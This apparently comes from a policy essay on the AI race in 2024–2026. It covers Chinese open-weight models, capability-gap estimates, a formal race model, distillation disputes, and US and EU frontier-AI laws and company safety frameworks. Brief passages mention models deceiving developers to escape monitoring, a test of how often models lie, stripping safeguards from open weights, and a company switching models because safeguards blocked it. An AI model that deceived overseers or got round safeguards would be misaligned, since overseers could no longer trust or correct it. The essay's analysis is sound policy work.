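In August 2026, the Chinese developer Z.ai announced that it would delay releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 by two weeks to strengthen safeguards, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that only selected security partners could use the model in the meantime. Z.ai had trained the model on such tasks, and it conceded that it could not control what people did with the weights after release. The delay was short and the release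 cannot be reversed, but a strict division between cautious American and incautious Chinese companies no longer fits very well.

### The open-weight market at the end of 2026

The best open-weight models at the end of 2026 are Chinese, and American companies use them. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's China committee reported on November 20 that businesses from startups to the Fortune 500 were adopting them because they were cheap, easy to customize and nearly as good as the leading models (IANS, *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI*, 2026). Airbnb and DoorDash both use Chinese models, though neither has paid a Chinese developer. Airbnb runs versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States to handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. DoorDash has deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost it at least $5,000 to run, and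 it thinks replacing one could take six months.

Customers who download the model for free have few ways to add to the soft pressure that Karnofsky was counting on, because they have no contract to cancel and the developer may not know they exist.

The Republican chairs who led the investigation had reason to stress the danger, because they were arguing for American alternatives. But they cite public reports that an attacker who breached several of South Korea's largest banks in September and October 2026 used a Chinese hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model. They also say that removing the safeguards from Z.ai's newest model costs a few thousand dollars.

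The United States has responded by releasing more open models. A bill to promote them was moving through Congress in September, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). In October the French company Mistral released the weights of its trillion-parameter Large 4, The Next Web reported. Amazon followed with Ergo on December 1. In Amazon's own coding test, Ergo passed 65% of the tasks at a tenth of the cost of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which passed 85%, according to The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026). Companies that switch from Qwen to Ergo will depend less on China, but there will be more strong models that nobody can withdraw.

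### How far behind, and how many

To measure the gap in months, evaluators find when the leading models first reached the follower's current score. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI found that every leading model on that scale since 2023 has been American, and that Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average. CAISI estimates each model's ability and each question's difficulty together from the pattern of right and wrong answers. In its report on DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) used benchmarks, some of them secret, that it had chosen before seeing the results.

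How far V4 Pro trailed American models depended heavily on the choice of benchmarks. By DeepSeek's published results, it was about as capable as American models two months old. On CAISI's tests, it resembled GPT-5, which was eight months old. V4 Pro scored 97% on one mathematics contest, close to the 100% scored by OpenAI's GPT-5.5, but only 44% on CAISI's secret programming test, where GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Developers may tune their models to well-known tests, so secret tests are probably a better measure of capability.

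The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measured hacking ability alone and found that the gap had narrowed since 2025, when it was between six and ten months. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) covers the same model as AISI's latest estimate.

| Comparison | Estimated gap | Measured by |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese and American models, average since 2023 | 7 months, ranging from 4 to 14 | Epoch AI |
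| Best open-weight and closed models, average since January 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | about 8 months | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2, overall ability, June 2026 | about 6 months | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2, hacking ability, June 2026 | 4 to 7 months | AISI |

A gap of four to eight months is a fair summary for the first half of 2026, but the evidence since then points both ways. In July, analysts said that Kimi K3, a new model from the Beijing company Moonshot, could bring the gap down to weeks (Shen, 2026, *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*). Four days later, the model scored 32.2% on hacking tasks in a joint British and American test, while the top American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). According to the House Homeland Security Committee, however, an American developer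 reported in September that Z.ai's newest model was about as good as Claude Mythos Preview at building complete exploits, programs that take advantage of security flaws. Anthropic had judged Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release five months earlier. In late November, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) suggested that export controls and a crackdown on copying could widen the overall gap to as much as nine months.

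Percentages are a less useful measure of the gap between US and Chinese models, because a few percentage points on a test that most models nearly pass can represent many months of progress. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance* (2026) gives a gap of 2.7%, from Stanford's AI Index.

Epoch AI's scores also allow a rough count of developers near the frontier. Epoch AI reports that the leading score has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024, so each point represents a little under a month of progress. The table applies that rate to each developer's best listed model in spring 2026.

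| Developer and model | Score | Months behind the leader |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 Pro | 159.4 | 0 |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 156.6 | 2.3 |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | 156.2 | 2.7 |
| Meta, Muse Spark | 155.1 | 3.6 |
| Moonshot, Kimi K2.6 | 151.6 | 6.6 |
| Alibaba, Qwen 3.6 Max | 150.2 | 7.9 |
| Z.ai, GLM-5.1 | 149.9 | 8.1 |

Four developers were within four months of the frontier, and seven were within about eight months. On CAISI's estimate, DeepSeek would be the eighth developer in that group. The scores are uncertain by several points, so the order could be wrong. The leaders also have stronger models they haven't released, so their real lead may be longer. In October, Moonshot's latest model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, ranked fourth on a different index, three points behind the top American model, according to the Korean newspaper report *중국 AI, 미국 턱밑 추격…문샷AI·딥시크 'AA 평가' 최상위권*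 (박, 2026).

### Why a lead wears away

Developers keep finding ways to get the same result from less computing. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimated the yearly saving. It used 1,324 scores from 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on one scale of capability. It then compared models within three families of Meta's Llama, because models in a family share a training recipe and differ mainly in the amount of computing. Within these families, capability rose by 0.168 units for each one-unit increase in the natural logarithm of training operations. Leading models gained a further 0.297 units a year that extra computing could not explain. The estimated yearly saving is therefore exp(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about sixfold.

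At that rate, a result that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take about 1.7 × 10²⁵ after one year and 2.8 × 10²⁴ after two. The estimate is very uncertain because it rests on only three families of models, and Ho and colleagues give a range from no improvement to fiftyfold. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses an earlier estimate of threefold a year, at which the same result would take 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations after two years. Chips also get cheaper, by a factor of about 1.3 a year. Together with the sixfold saving, this would cut the cost of a $100 million training run to about $13 million after one year and $1.6 million after two.

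The leaders benefit from better methods too, which is why Chinese developers have stayed about seven months behind them for years. But if a certain level of capability is dangerous, the number of developers who can afford to reach it soon after the leader matters more than who reaches it first. That number grows even when the leader's advantage stays the same.

Followers sometimes reduce training compute much faster than sixfold a year. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations, about an eleventh of its rather speculative figure for GPT-5. Kimi K2.5 appeared less than six months after GPT-5 and scored only two points lower. In that time, a sixfold yearly reduction would have lowered the compute needed to only a little under half. The estimate for GPT-5 may be too high, or Moonshot may have better methods or have learned from other companies' models.

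Learning from another company's model usually means distillation. A developer puts many questions to a stronger model, saves the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The developer pays for the questions and the training but skips much of the trial and error that went into training the stronger model. DeepSeek showed how well this works when it distilled R1 into smaller models. A version of Qwen with 32 billion parameters solved 72.6% of the problems in a mathematics contest after training on R1's answers, compared with 47% when DeepSeek trained the same base model directly by trial and error.

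OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence of DeepSeek distilling its models. DeepSeek replied in the Nature paper that it had not done so deliberately, but that the web pages it trained on contained answers that OpenAI's models had written. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and another Chinese developer, MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. The House committees wrote that federal investigations had found the same practice among major Chinese developers. The accusers have a commercial or political interest in the claim. Anthropic attributed only about 150,000 of the exchanges to DeepSeek, so its accusation bears less on DeepSeek than on Moonshot and MiniMax.

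How much Chinese developers rely on distillation matters for any plan to slow down. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) separate what these developers achieve with their own chips, staff and data from what they derive from the United States through distillation, smuggled chips and other routes. If most of their progress is derived, American developers who slow down will also slow them, but if most of it is homegrown, they will catch up. We can't tell which is true from a seven-month gap measured while no one is slowing down.

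### A model of the race

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models mathematically how competition could affect safety. Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

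A team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 it doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The higher μ is, the more the race depends on skill rather than on cutting corners. Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, the point at which no team can do better by changing only its own safety level.

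Suppose that none of the n teams knows any team's capability, even its own, and that all choose the same safety level s. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e, where e is the level of enmity. But the team would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and in those cases the cut adds ε to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when s = μ/(en). If that value is more than 1, the teams choose full safety. More teams and more enmity both lower s.

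If each team knows its own capability and nobody else's, a team with capability x chooses s = x/(en − e + 1), again up to a maximum of 1. Weak teams take the most risk because they need luck as well as speed to win.

When all the capabilities are public, the strongest team wins, and its safety level, s, depends on its lead over the second team, Δ. The second team could overtake it by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ. This is worth doing if s − Δ is more than s(1 − e), the second team's expected payoff if it lets the leader win. The leader can therefore keep its safety level at Δ/e at most, so if its lead halves, its safety level does too.

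The next table gives the chance of disaster under these formulas when μ = 2 and e = 1. The inputs are only illustrative.

| Teams | No capabilities known | Each team knows its own | All capabilities public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 8 | 75% | 78% | 78% |

More teams make the race more dangerous in every column of the table. An exception arises when skill matters much more than corner-cutting and each team knows only its own capability, because the winner of a large field is then likely to be capable enough to win without taking risks. Less enmity reduces the danger considerably. With five teams and public capabilities, halving enmity lowers the chance of disaster from 67% to 45%.

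In the table, more information means more danger, which is an argument against developers publishing their test results. But the effect is large only when there are two teams. With eight, choosing openness over secrecy changes the result by three points. If the real race resembles the model at all, the case for secrecy is weaker in the crowded field of 2026 than it would have been when one or two companies were far ahead.

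The reaction to R1 fits the public column fairly well. Everyone could see that the lead had shrunk, and OpenAI hurried some releases. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests of new models from months to days, and people familiar with the tests blamed competition. They had several competitors in mind, so the pressure came only partly from DeepSeek. Z.ai's delay of GLM-5.3 in 2026 and OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra count against the model, because both companies had rivals close by.

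The model also fixes each team's capability independently, whereas distillation and published papers let followers gain from the leader's work, which keeps Δ small however fast the leader advances. And the model ends with the first AI, so the losing teams cannot cause a disaster. In reality they release their models too, and each additional developer adds its own risk.

### Whether anyone could have contained DeepSeek

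R1 was not powerful enough to cause a catastrophe, so nobody needed to contain it in Karnofsky's sense. Its release still shows that cautious developers could have done very little about a company they did not control.

A deal between rivals wasn't feasible because DeepSeek had no ties to the American companies and gained nothing by waiting for them, and the US–China talks of 2026 were more than a year away. Threat assessment came after the weights were public, and users mostly ignored it. OpenAI practiced selective sharing when it hid o1's reasoning, but releasing the model still showed other developers that the approach worked. Karnofsky had warned in 2022 that news of what the best systems can do might give less careful developers ideas. OpenAI could have avoided this only by keeping o1 to itself, which a company that needs revenue to keep competing can rarely do.

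Karnofsky suggested that governments monitor projects that use huge amounts of computing, but such monitoring would probably have missed R1. Epoch AI estimates that training the May 2025 version of R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. President Biden's 2023 order had required American developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, 25 times as much. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says that monitors must cover more and more computing over time to keep detecting the same capability. A reporting threshold low enough to catch R1 in 2025 would soon have covered many ordinary projects.

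Export controls were the strongest measure anyone tried, and only governments could impose them. Nvidia had designed the H800 to comply with the first American controls, and the United States didn't ban its sale to China until October 2023. An earlier ban might have delayed DeepSeek, and Liang's complaint suggests that the later one hurt. Developers could lobby for such controls, as Anthropic did, and make distillation harder by watching for suspicious accounts. Both measures slow a follower but don't stop it. Karnofsky's more drastic options, cyberattacks and military threats, would have been grossly disproportionate against a company whose model's worst behavior was answering harmful questions.

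The remaining option is defensive deployment, which doesn't require the other developer's consent. Cautious companies can use a lead of four to eight months to find and fix the flaws that the next open-weight model will be able to exploit. Even here, the distinction between cautious and incautious developers isn't clear-cut. When Hugging Face, which hosts open models, investigated a breach involving OpenAI's systems in 2026, it used Z.ai's GLM-5.2 because the safeguards on American models had blocked its requests.

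## Governments turn from safety to speed, 2024 to mid-2026

Only governments could have done much to slow DeepSeek, and Karnofsky had hoped they would turn company promises into regulation and treaties. In late 2023 several governments seemed to be starting to do this, barely a year after he had thought it too early to push for a regulator. By early 2025 the United States had changed course, and its officials spoke of AI mainly as a race to win.

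Governments changed what they said more than what they required of developers, because they had required so little to begin with.

### The high point, 2023–2024

On October 30, 2023, President Biden signed an executive order that relied on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that gives the president some control over industry for national defense. Any company training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations had to tell the government about the training run, its protections for the weights and the results of its safety tests. The company did not need permission to train or release the model, whatever the tests showed.

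Two days later the British government opened the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The European Union and twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Britain and the United States both announced safety institutes, government bodies staffed to test advanced models. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, ten countries and the EU agreed to link such institutes in a network, and sixteen companies made safety pledges.

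The declarations were not binding, and the institutes could test a model only if its developer agreed. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the American institute access to new models before release. So even when governments were most focused on safety, the only legal duty the United States placed specifically on frontier developers was a duty to report.

### The veto of SB 1047

California came closest to imposing a duty to stop. SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener, covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety protocol, keep the ability to shut the model down completely and hire an outside auditor every year. The bill would also have forbidden them to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties or a cyberattack causing at least $500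 million in damage. That ban resembled an if-then commitment, but a court could have enforced it.

OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. Anthropic, which presents itself as careful, asked the legislature to soften it by removing penalties for poor precautions that had not yet led to harm, arguing that nobody knew enough to prescribe the right ones. It got much of what it wanted and then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

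Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. He objected that it singled out models by size and cost, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. He also refused to "settle for a solution that is not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis" (quoted in California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025), and he appointed a group of experts to propose something better.

His point about size looked stronger four months later, when DeepSeek released R1, which had needed far less computing power than the bill's threshold. His demand for evidence is harder to meet. If the danger stays ambiguous until models are very powerful, as Karnofsky assumed, a government that waits for good measurements will act late. The veto removed no existing duty, but it showed other legislators what a governor friendly to the industry would refuse to sign.

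### Washington, Paris and the new names

President Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, his first day in office and the day DeepSeek released R1. This changed the law, since the Biden-era requirement had been mandatory, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026). The practical loss was modest because the Commerce Department had proposed a rule for regular reports but never completed it. Still, the federal government had given up its right to learn what the largest training runs had produced, and any later administration would have to rebuild that system.

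The Paris summit in February 2025, which its French hosts called the AI Action Summit, changed no one's obligations. Vice President JD Vance told the audience, "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety." He wanted to talk about opportunity, and he warned Europeans that too much regulation could kill the industry. About sixty countries, including China, supported the nonbinding closing declaration, but the United States and Britain declined to sign it. Britain said, among other reasons, that the declaration did too little to address national security, so its refusal was not simply a choice of speed over safety.

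Days later Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and told it to concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and crime, leaving bias and free speech to others. In June the US Commerce Department turned its own institute into CAISI, dropping "safety" from the name. Both institutes went on testing models, and neither lost any legal power, since they had never been able to demand a model from a developer. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a law firm, traces CAISI's voluntary agreements with developers back to the Biden years and lists their main subjects as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, which all concern what people might do with a model. Misalignment had a less secure place in the American program.

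The White House published its AI Action Plan in July 2025 under the title *Winning the Race*. The plan called for faster construction of data centers, fewer regulations and more exports of American AI. It also recommended research on how models work internally and how to control them, and government tests of frontier models for national security risks. It imposed no new duties on developers. The plan made the race Karnofsky described American government policy, and treated the dangers he compared to mines as a problem for researchers.

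### Federal attempts to override the states

With no federal requirement in place, any binding rule in the United States had to come from a state. MultiState (2025), which tracks state legislation, counted 1,102 state AI bills in 2025. Only a dozen, in nine states, concerned catastrophic risk, while 320 concerned deepfakes.

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision. In December Trump signed an executive order that set up a team of government lawyers to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal funds. The order could not cancel state laws itself, and in March 2026 the White House asked Congress to do so. An industry executive told CPO Magazine that the proposal had not become law by June.

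Every attempt to remove state duties had therefore failed by mid-2026. The attempts may still have made legislators more cautious about what they asked for, though other pressures also encouraged caution.

### What California and New York require

Newsom signed SB 53, Wiener's second attempt, exactly a year after vetoing the first. It took effect on January 1, 2026. The database AGORA reproduces the act in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting later fine-tuning, and puts its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Such a developer must:

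- publish a framework describing how it sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, chooses safeguards, uses outside assessors, protects unreleased weights and manages risks from its own internal use of models;
- follow that framework, review it every year, and publish any material change within 30 days with a justification;
- publish a report with each new frontier model that summarizes its assessments of catastrophic risk;
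- send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from internal use;
- report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger.

The act protects whistleblowers and lets the attorney general seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a developer's failure to follow its own framework.

Legislators openly copied the act's central requirement, a safety framework, from the companies. In the act's opening findings, they described such frameworks as "an industry best practice" that the major developers had already adopted, and complained only that some developers reported too little. According to the Assembly committee's final analysis, *SB 53* (2025), the act sets no particular standard for what a framework must contain. Anthropic supported the bill.

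Wiener had also conceded a good deal to opponents. According to the committee's analysis, he removed the requirement for independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and lowered the maximum penalty from $10 million. He also narrowed the definition of a critical incident. If a foreign spy agency stole a frontier model's weights today, the developer would have to report the theft as an incident only once it had led to death or injury. Karnofsky wanted warnings before harm occurred, but most of the act's incident reporting begins afterwards. The main exception is when a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring in a way that shows a markedly higher catastrophic risk, which counts as an incident even if nobody is hurt.

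New York similarly narrowed its AI safety bill, in less time. The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, would have forbidden large developers to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She proposed a complete rewrite, and lawmakers won back some of what she had cut, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). She signed the act in December 2025 on the condition that the legislature amend it, and signed the amendments in March 2026.

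The final version drops the ban on deployment and takes its framework and transparency requirements almost word for word from California's law, as the law firm Wiley explains in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Developers have only 72 hours to report an incident, and fines rise to $3 million after a first violation. The act also creates an office in the state's financial regulator that can write further reporting rules. That office may matter more than the shorter deadline, because it can ask for more information without another vote. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027.

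### The European rules

The EU had started earlier and gone further. Its AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires companies that offer general-purpose models in Europe to document them and respect copyright. Developers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce "systemic" risks, such as help with biological weapons or loss of control over the model. The act presumes that a model is in this group if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. These duties began in August 2025, but companies have until August 2027 to meet them for models that were already on the market.

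A developer can show that it complies by signing a voluntary Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral among the signatories. xAI signed only the part on safety and security. No major Chinese developer is on the list. Euronews (2025) reported that Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code would restrict innovation. Companies that do not sign must still obey the act and show by other means that they do.

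The Code's safety chapter, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces, resembles the early RSPs. Each signatory writes a framework that divides dangerous capabilities into measurable tiers and states which safeguards it would need at each tier. The Code also requires steps that a company might not choose for itself. Each signatory must estimate when its models will reach the next tier, leave a safety margin for errors in its tests, and justify its decision to go ahead in a report to the EU's AI Office before the model goes on sale. In most cases it must also let independent evaluators examine the model.

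Unlike both American acts, the Code also commits signatories to continue developing, selling or using a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. Otherwise, they must reduce the risks first, and may have to withhold or recall the model. Each developer defines "acceptable" for itself, but has to defend its definition to the AI Office.

The Code exempts signatories from protecting a model against theft once someone has released a more capable model for anyone to download. Since the best open-weight models trailed the leading models by roughly four to eight months in early 2026, the duty to protect a new frontier model could lapse within a year. The exemption is sensible for any single model, because a thief gains little from stealing something worse than a free download, but it makes European security rules depend partly on what developers in Hangzhou and Beijing decide to release.

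Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these rules. It can demand access to a model, require safeguards, and fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Under the provision quoted in the European Commission's *Article 93*, it may also ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and a developer that ignores the request risks a fine. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes discussions with developers as its "first tool of choice".

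The European delays reported in 2026 mostly concerned other parts of the act. ActuIA's *AI Act* reported that about fifty members of an industry group, the EU AI Champions Initiative, had called for a moratorium in 2025. In July 2026 the EU postponed its rules for "high-risk" uses of AI until December 2027 for systems used in fields such as hiring, education and policing, and until August 2028 for those built into products such as medical devices. The same law left the timetable for frontier developers unchanged and, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), widened the AI Office's powers.

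Understaffing may limit enforcement more than the delays do. The experts who led drafting of the Code's safety chapter wanted 100 people in the AI Office's safety unit. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a later report by the think tank Pour Demain, which found the office's planned staffing and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

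| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered by the main safety duties | Above 10²⁶ operations | Above 10²⁶ operations | Presumed above 10²⁵ operations |
| Who sets the danger thresholds | The developer | The developer | The developer, which must justify them to the AI Office |
| Time to report an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
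| Power to halt a release | None in the act | None in the act | The Commission can request restriction, withdrawal or recall in the EU |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | €15 million or 3% of revenue, whichever is higher |
| Status in late 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 |

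None of these thresholds would have covered R1, but a lower one would be hard to enforce. The Code's drafters expected the safety duties to apply to five to fifteen companies, and warned that hundreds of models could exceed the European threshold within a few years, far more than a small office could examine closely.

### Did company promises become law?

Karnofsky's path from voluntary practice to regulation arguably worked, though only in a limited form. He and METR were promoting safety frameworks as a new idea in 2023, and by the start of 2026 California required the largest developers to publish one and follow it, which is quick for legislation. The law also makes promises in those frameworks enforceable. OpenAI's Superalignment team could not get the computing power the company had announced for it, but if a developer now writes such a promise into its framework and ignores it, the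 attorney general can sue.

The opposing view is that the path failed, because it was supposed to end with governments able to stop dangerous projects. California law lets a developer choose its own thresholds and safeguards, and weaken them if it publishes the change and a justification. The penalty for ignoring its own framework also gives a developer a reason to promise less, since a vague framework is hard to violate.

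Suppose a developer with $10 billion in annual revenue wants to release a model that its tests suggest could help a novice build a biological weapon. In California it would have to publish a summary of its findings. If its framework ruled out the release, it could rewrite the framework first, or accept a fine of up to $1 million per violation, less than an hour's revenue. In Europe the Commission could fine it up to $300 million, or about eleven days' revenue, and ask it to withdraw the model. That would be a serious penalty, but the developer could still sell the model in the United States or use it internally.

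The pessimistic view is therefore closer to the truth about the United States, and Europe is a partial exception. None of the summits led to a treaty. Publication still has some value, because a developer that had to describe such a test result in public would face questions from its staff, investors and legislators, and might back down. But Karnofsky was already counting on this kind of soft pressure in 2022, and publication only adds better information.

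Karnofsky reached a similar verdict in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, in February 2026. He wrote that much of the most promising regulation consisted of requiring AI developers to have something like an RSP. But he thought no legislature had come close to requiring specific, ambitious safeguards, or a pause under certain conditions. He concluded that, in the political climate of the time, governments would much more readily require "practices that AI developers already carry out" than practices nobody had tried. In his experience, officials cared enormously about whether a safety measure would slow the industry.

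He was defending Anthropic's decision to drop its own commitment to pause, so it suited him to find that such commitments had not led to law, but the history of the bills supports him. In 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI had both published frameworks under which they would hold a model back in some circumstances, and SB 1047 would have made roughly that promise enforceable. OpenAI opposed it. New York's legislature tried again, but the governor took the ban out. The laws that passed required companies to publish frameworks, which they were already doing, but did not require them to hold models back, which they had only promised to do in an emergency.

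His verdict is a little too sweeping for Europe, where the Code lets companies go ahead only if the risk is acceptable. But the Code also supports his explanation, because its drafters based that condition on thresholds and safeguards that companies had designed.

Karnofsky came to hope instead that companies would adopt more safety measures that do not slow them down, and that governments would then require everyone to adopt them. This approach could produce many useful rules, but it seems unlikely to produce one that makes developers slow down, because it excludes measures that do so. He acknowledged that the political climate might change, and it began to change within weeks.

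### Washington's partial return, spring 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced it was limiting the release of Claude Mythos Preview because of its skill at finding and exploiting security flaws. This alarmed officials who had shown little interest in AI safety. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported that by early May the White House was considering an order that would give the government a formal role in vetting all new models. Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed that month to let CAISI test their models before release, according to TechYes' *Trump ai executive order* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to such testing in 2024.

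The order Trump signed was narrower than an earlier draft. Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) reported that the draft gave the government up to 90 days to review advanced models, but Trump called off the signing because he feared the order would weaken America's lead over China. A source told Axios for *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, then secured a 30-day window and a voluntary system, although others had pushed for a mandatory one.

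Trump's June 2 order invites developers to give the government access to their most powerful models up to 30 days before release. It also sets up classified tests of models' hacking abilities, according to JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models*, and explicitly rules out any reading that creates a mandatory license. Biden had required companies to hand over their test results, whereas Trump's order may let the government examine the model itself, which could reveal much more, but only if the developer offers it.

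Mythos is some evidence for Karnofsky's view that demonstrating a danger can change minds, since it moved an administration that had spent more than a year removing obstacles for developers. But the shift was mostly in tone, and it concerned hacking. A model's ability to hack is easier to demonstrate than its aims. The June 2 order gave developers no new legal duties to the federal government. It requested early access to their models, which five of the largest developers had already agreed to give.

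## Safety frameworks spread, and OpenAI adds a clause about rivals

American state laws mostly hold frontier developers to whatever they have written in their own safety frameworks, so the wording of those frameworks matters. Karnofsky had hoped that soft pressure would spread such promises and that companies would find them hard to abandon. The promises spread quickly between 2023 and 2025 but were less durable, and several companies added clauses that let them do less in response to their rivals' behavior.

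### From one company to twelve

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework in December. Google DeepMind's version list dates its first Frontier Safety Framework to May 17, 2024. Four days later, sixteen companies signed the Seoul pledges. Each promised to decide at what point a model's risks became intolerable, to explain how it would stay below that point, and not to develop or deploy the model if it could not. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit*, the signatories came from the United States, Europe, the Middle East and Asia, and they promised to publish their frameworks. The deadline was the Paris summit in February 2025.

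In August 2024 only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had detailed policies. By March 2025 METR (2025) counted twelve companies with such policies, adding Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, Nvidia, Cohere, Naver, G42 and the coding startup Magic. Ten of the twelve were among the original sixteen signatories. The other six signatories, including IBM, Mistral and Zhipu, were not on METR's list.

Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI published safety frameworks within about a week, just before the Paris summit or as it opened. A deadline that governments were watching probably did more to produce them than pressure from recruits and investors. The spread of these frameworks still supports Karnofsky's hope, but governments had to organize it.

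METR grouped the policies' common elements under nine headings. Most companies name capabilities that would be dangerous, say how they will protect the model's weights and limit misuse, and describe conditions for halting deployment or development. They intend to test models' full capabilities during training, before deployment and after it. They also describe some internal and external oversight, and they plan to revise the policy over time.

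METR found substantial differences under the shared headings. Nvidia and Cohere put more weight on risks in particular fields of use than on catastrophe, while xAI and Magic relied heavily on benchmark scores. In August 2025 xAI set a condition that its models lie less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure. Outsiders can easily check this, but the standard is weak, since a model that lies 45% of the time would pass.

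### What OpenAI changed in April 2025

OpenAI replaced its 2023 framework on April 15, 2025. The new *Preparedness Framework* (2025) concerns "severe harm", which it defines as killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or causing economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. It has two capability levels, High and Critical. A High model makes an existing danger significantly worse, for example by helping someone with basic technical training make a known biological weapon. A Critical model creates an unprecedented danger, for example by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help.

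| | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Levels | Low, medium, high, critical | High, Critical |
| Main dangers | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; persuasion; model autonomy | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI self-improvement |
| Condition for release | Risk of medium or lower after safeguards | For High models, safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk |
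| Condition for further development | Risk of high or lower after safeguards | For Critical models, safeguards during development, and a halt until OpenAI has specified them |
| Tests during training | At every doubling of effective computing power | At a stage OpenAI selects, if it expects severe risk before release |

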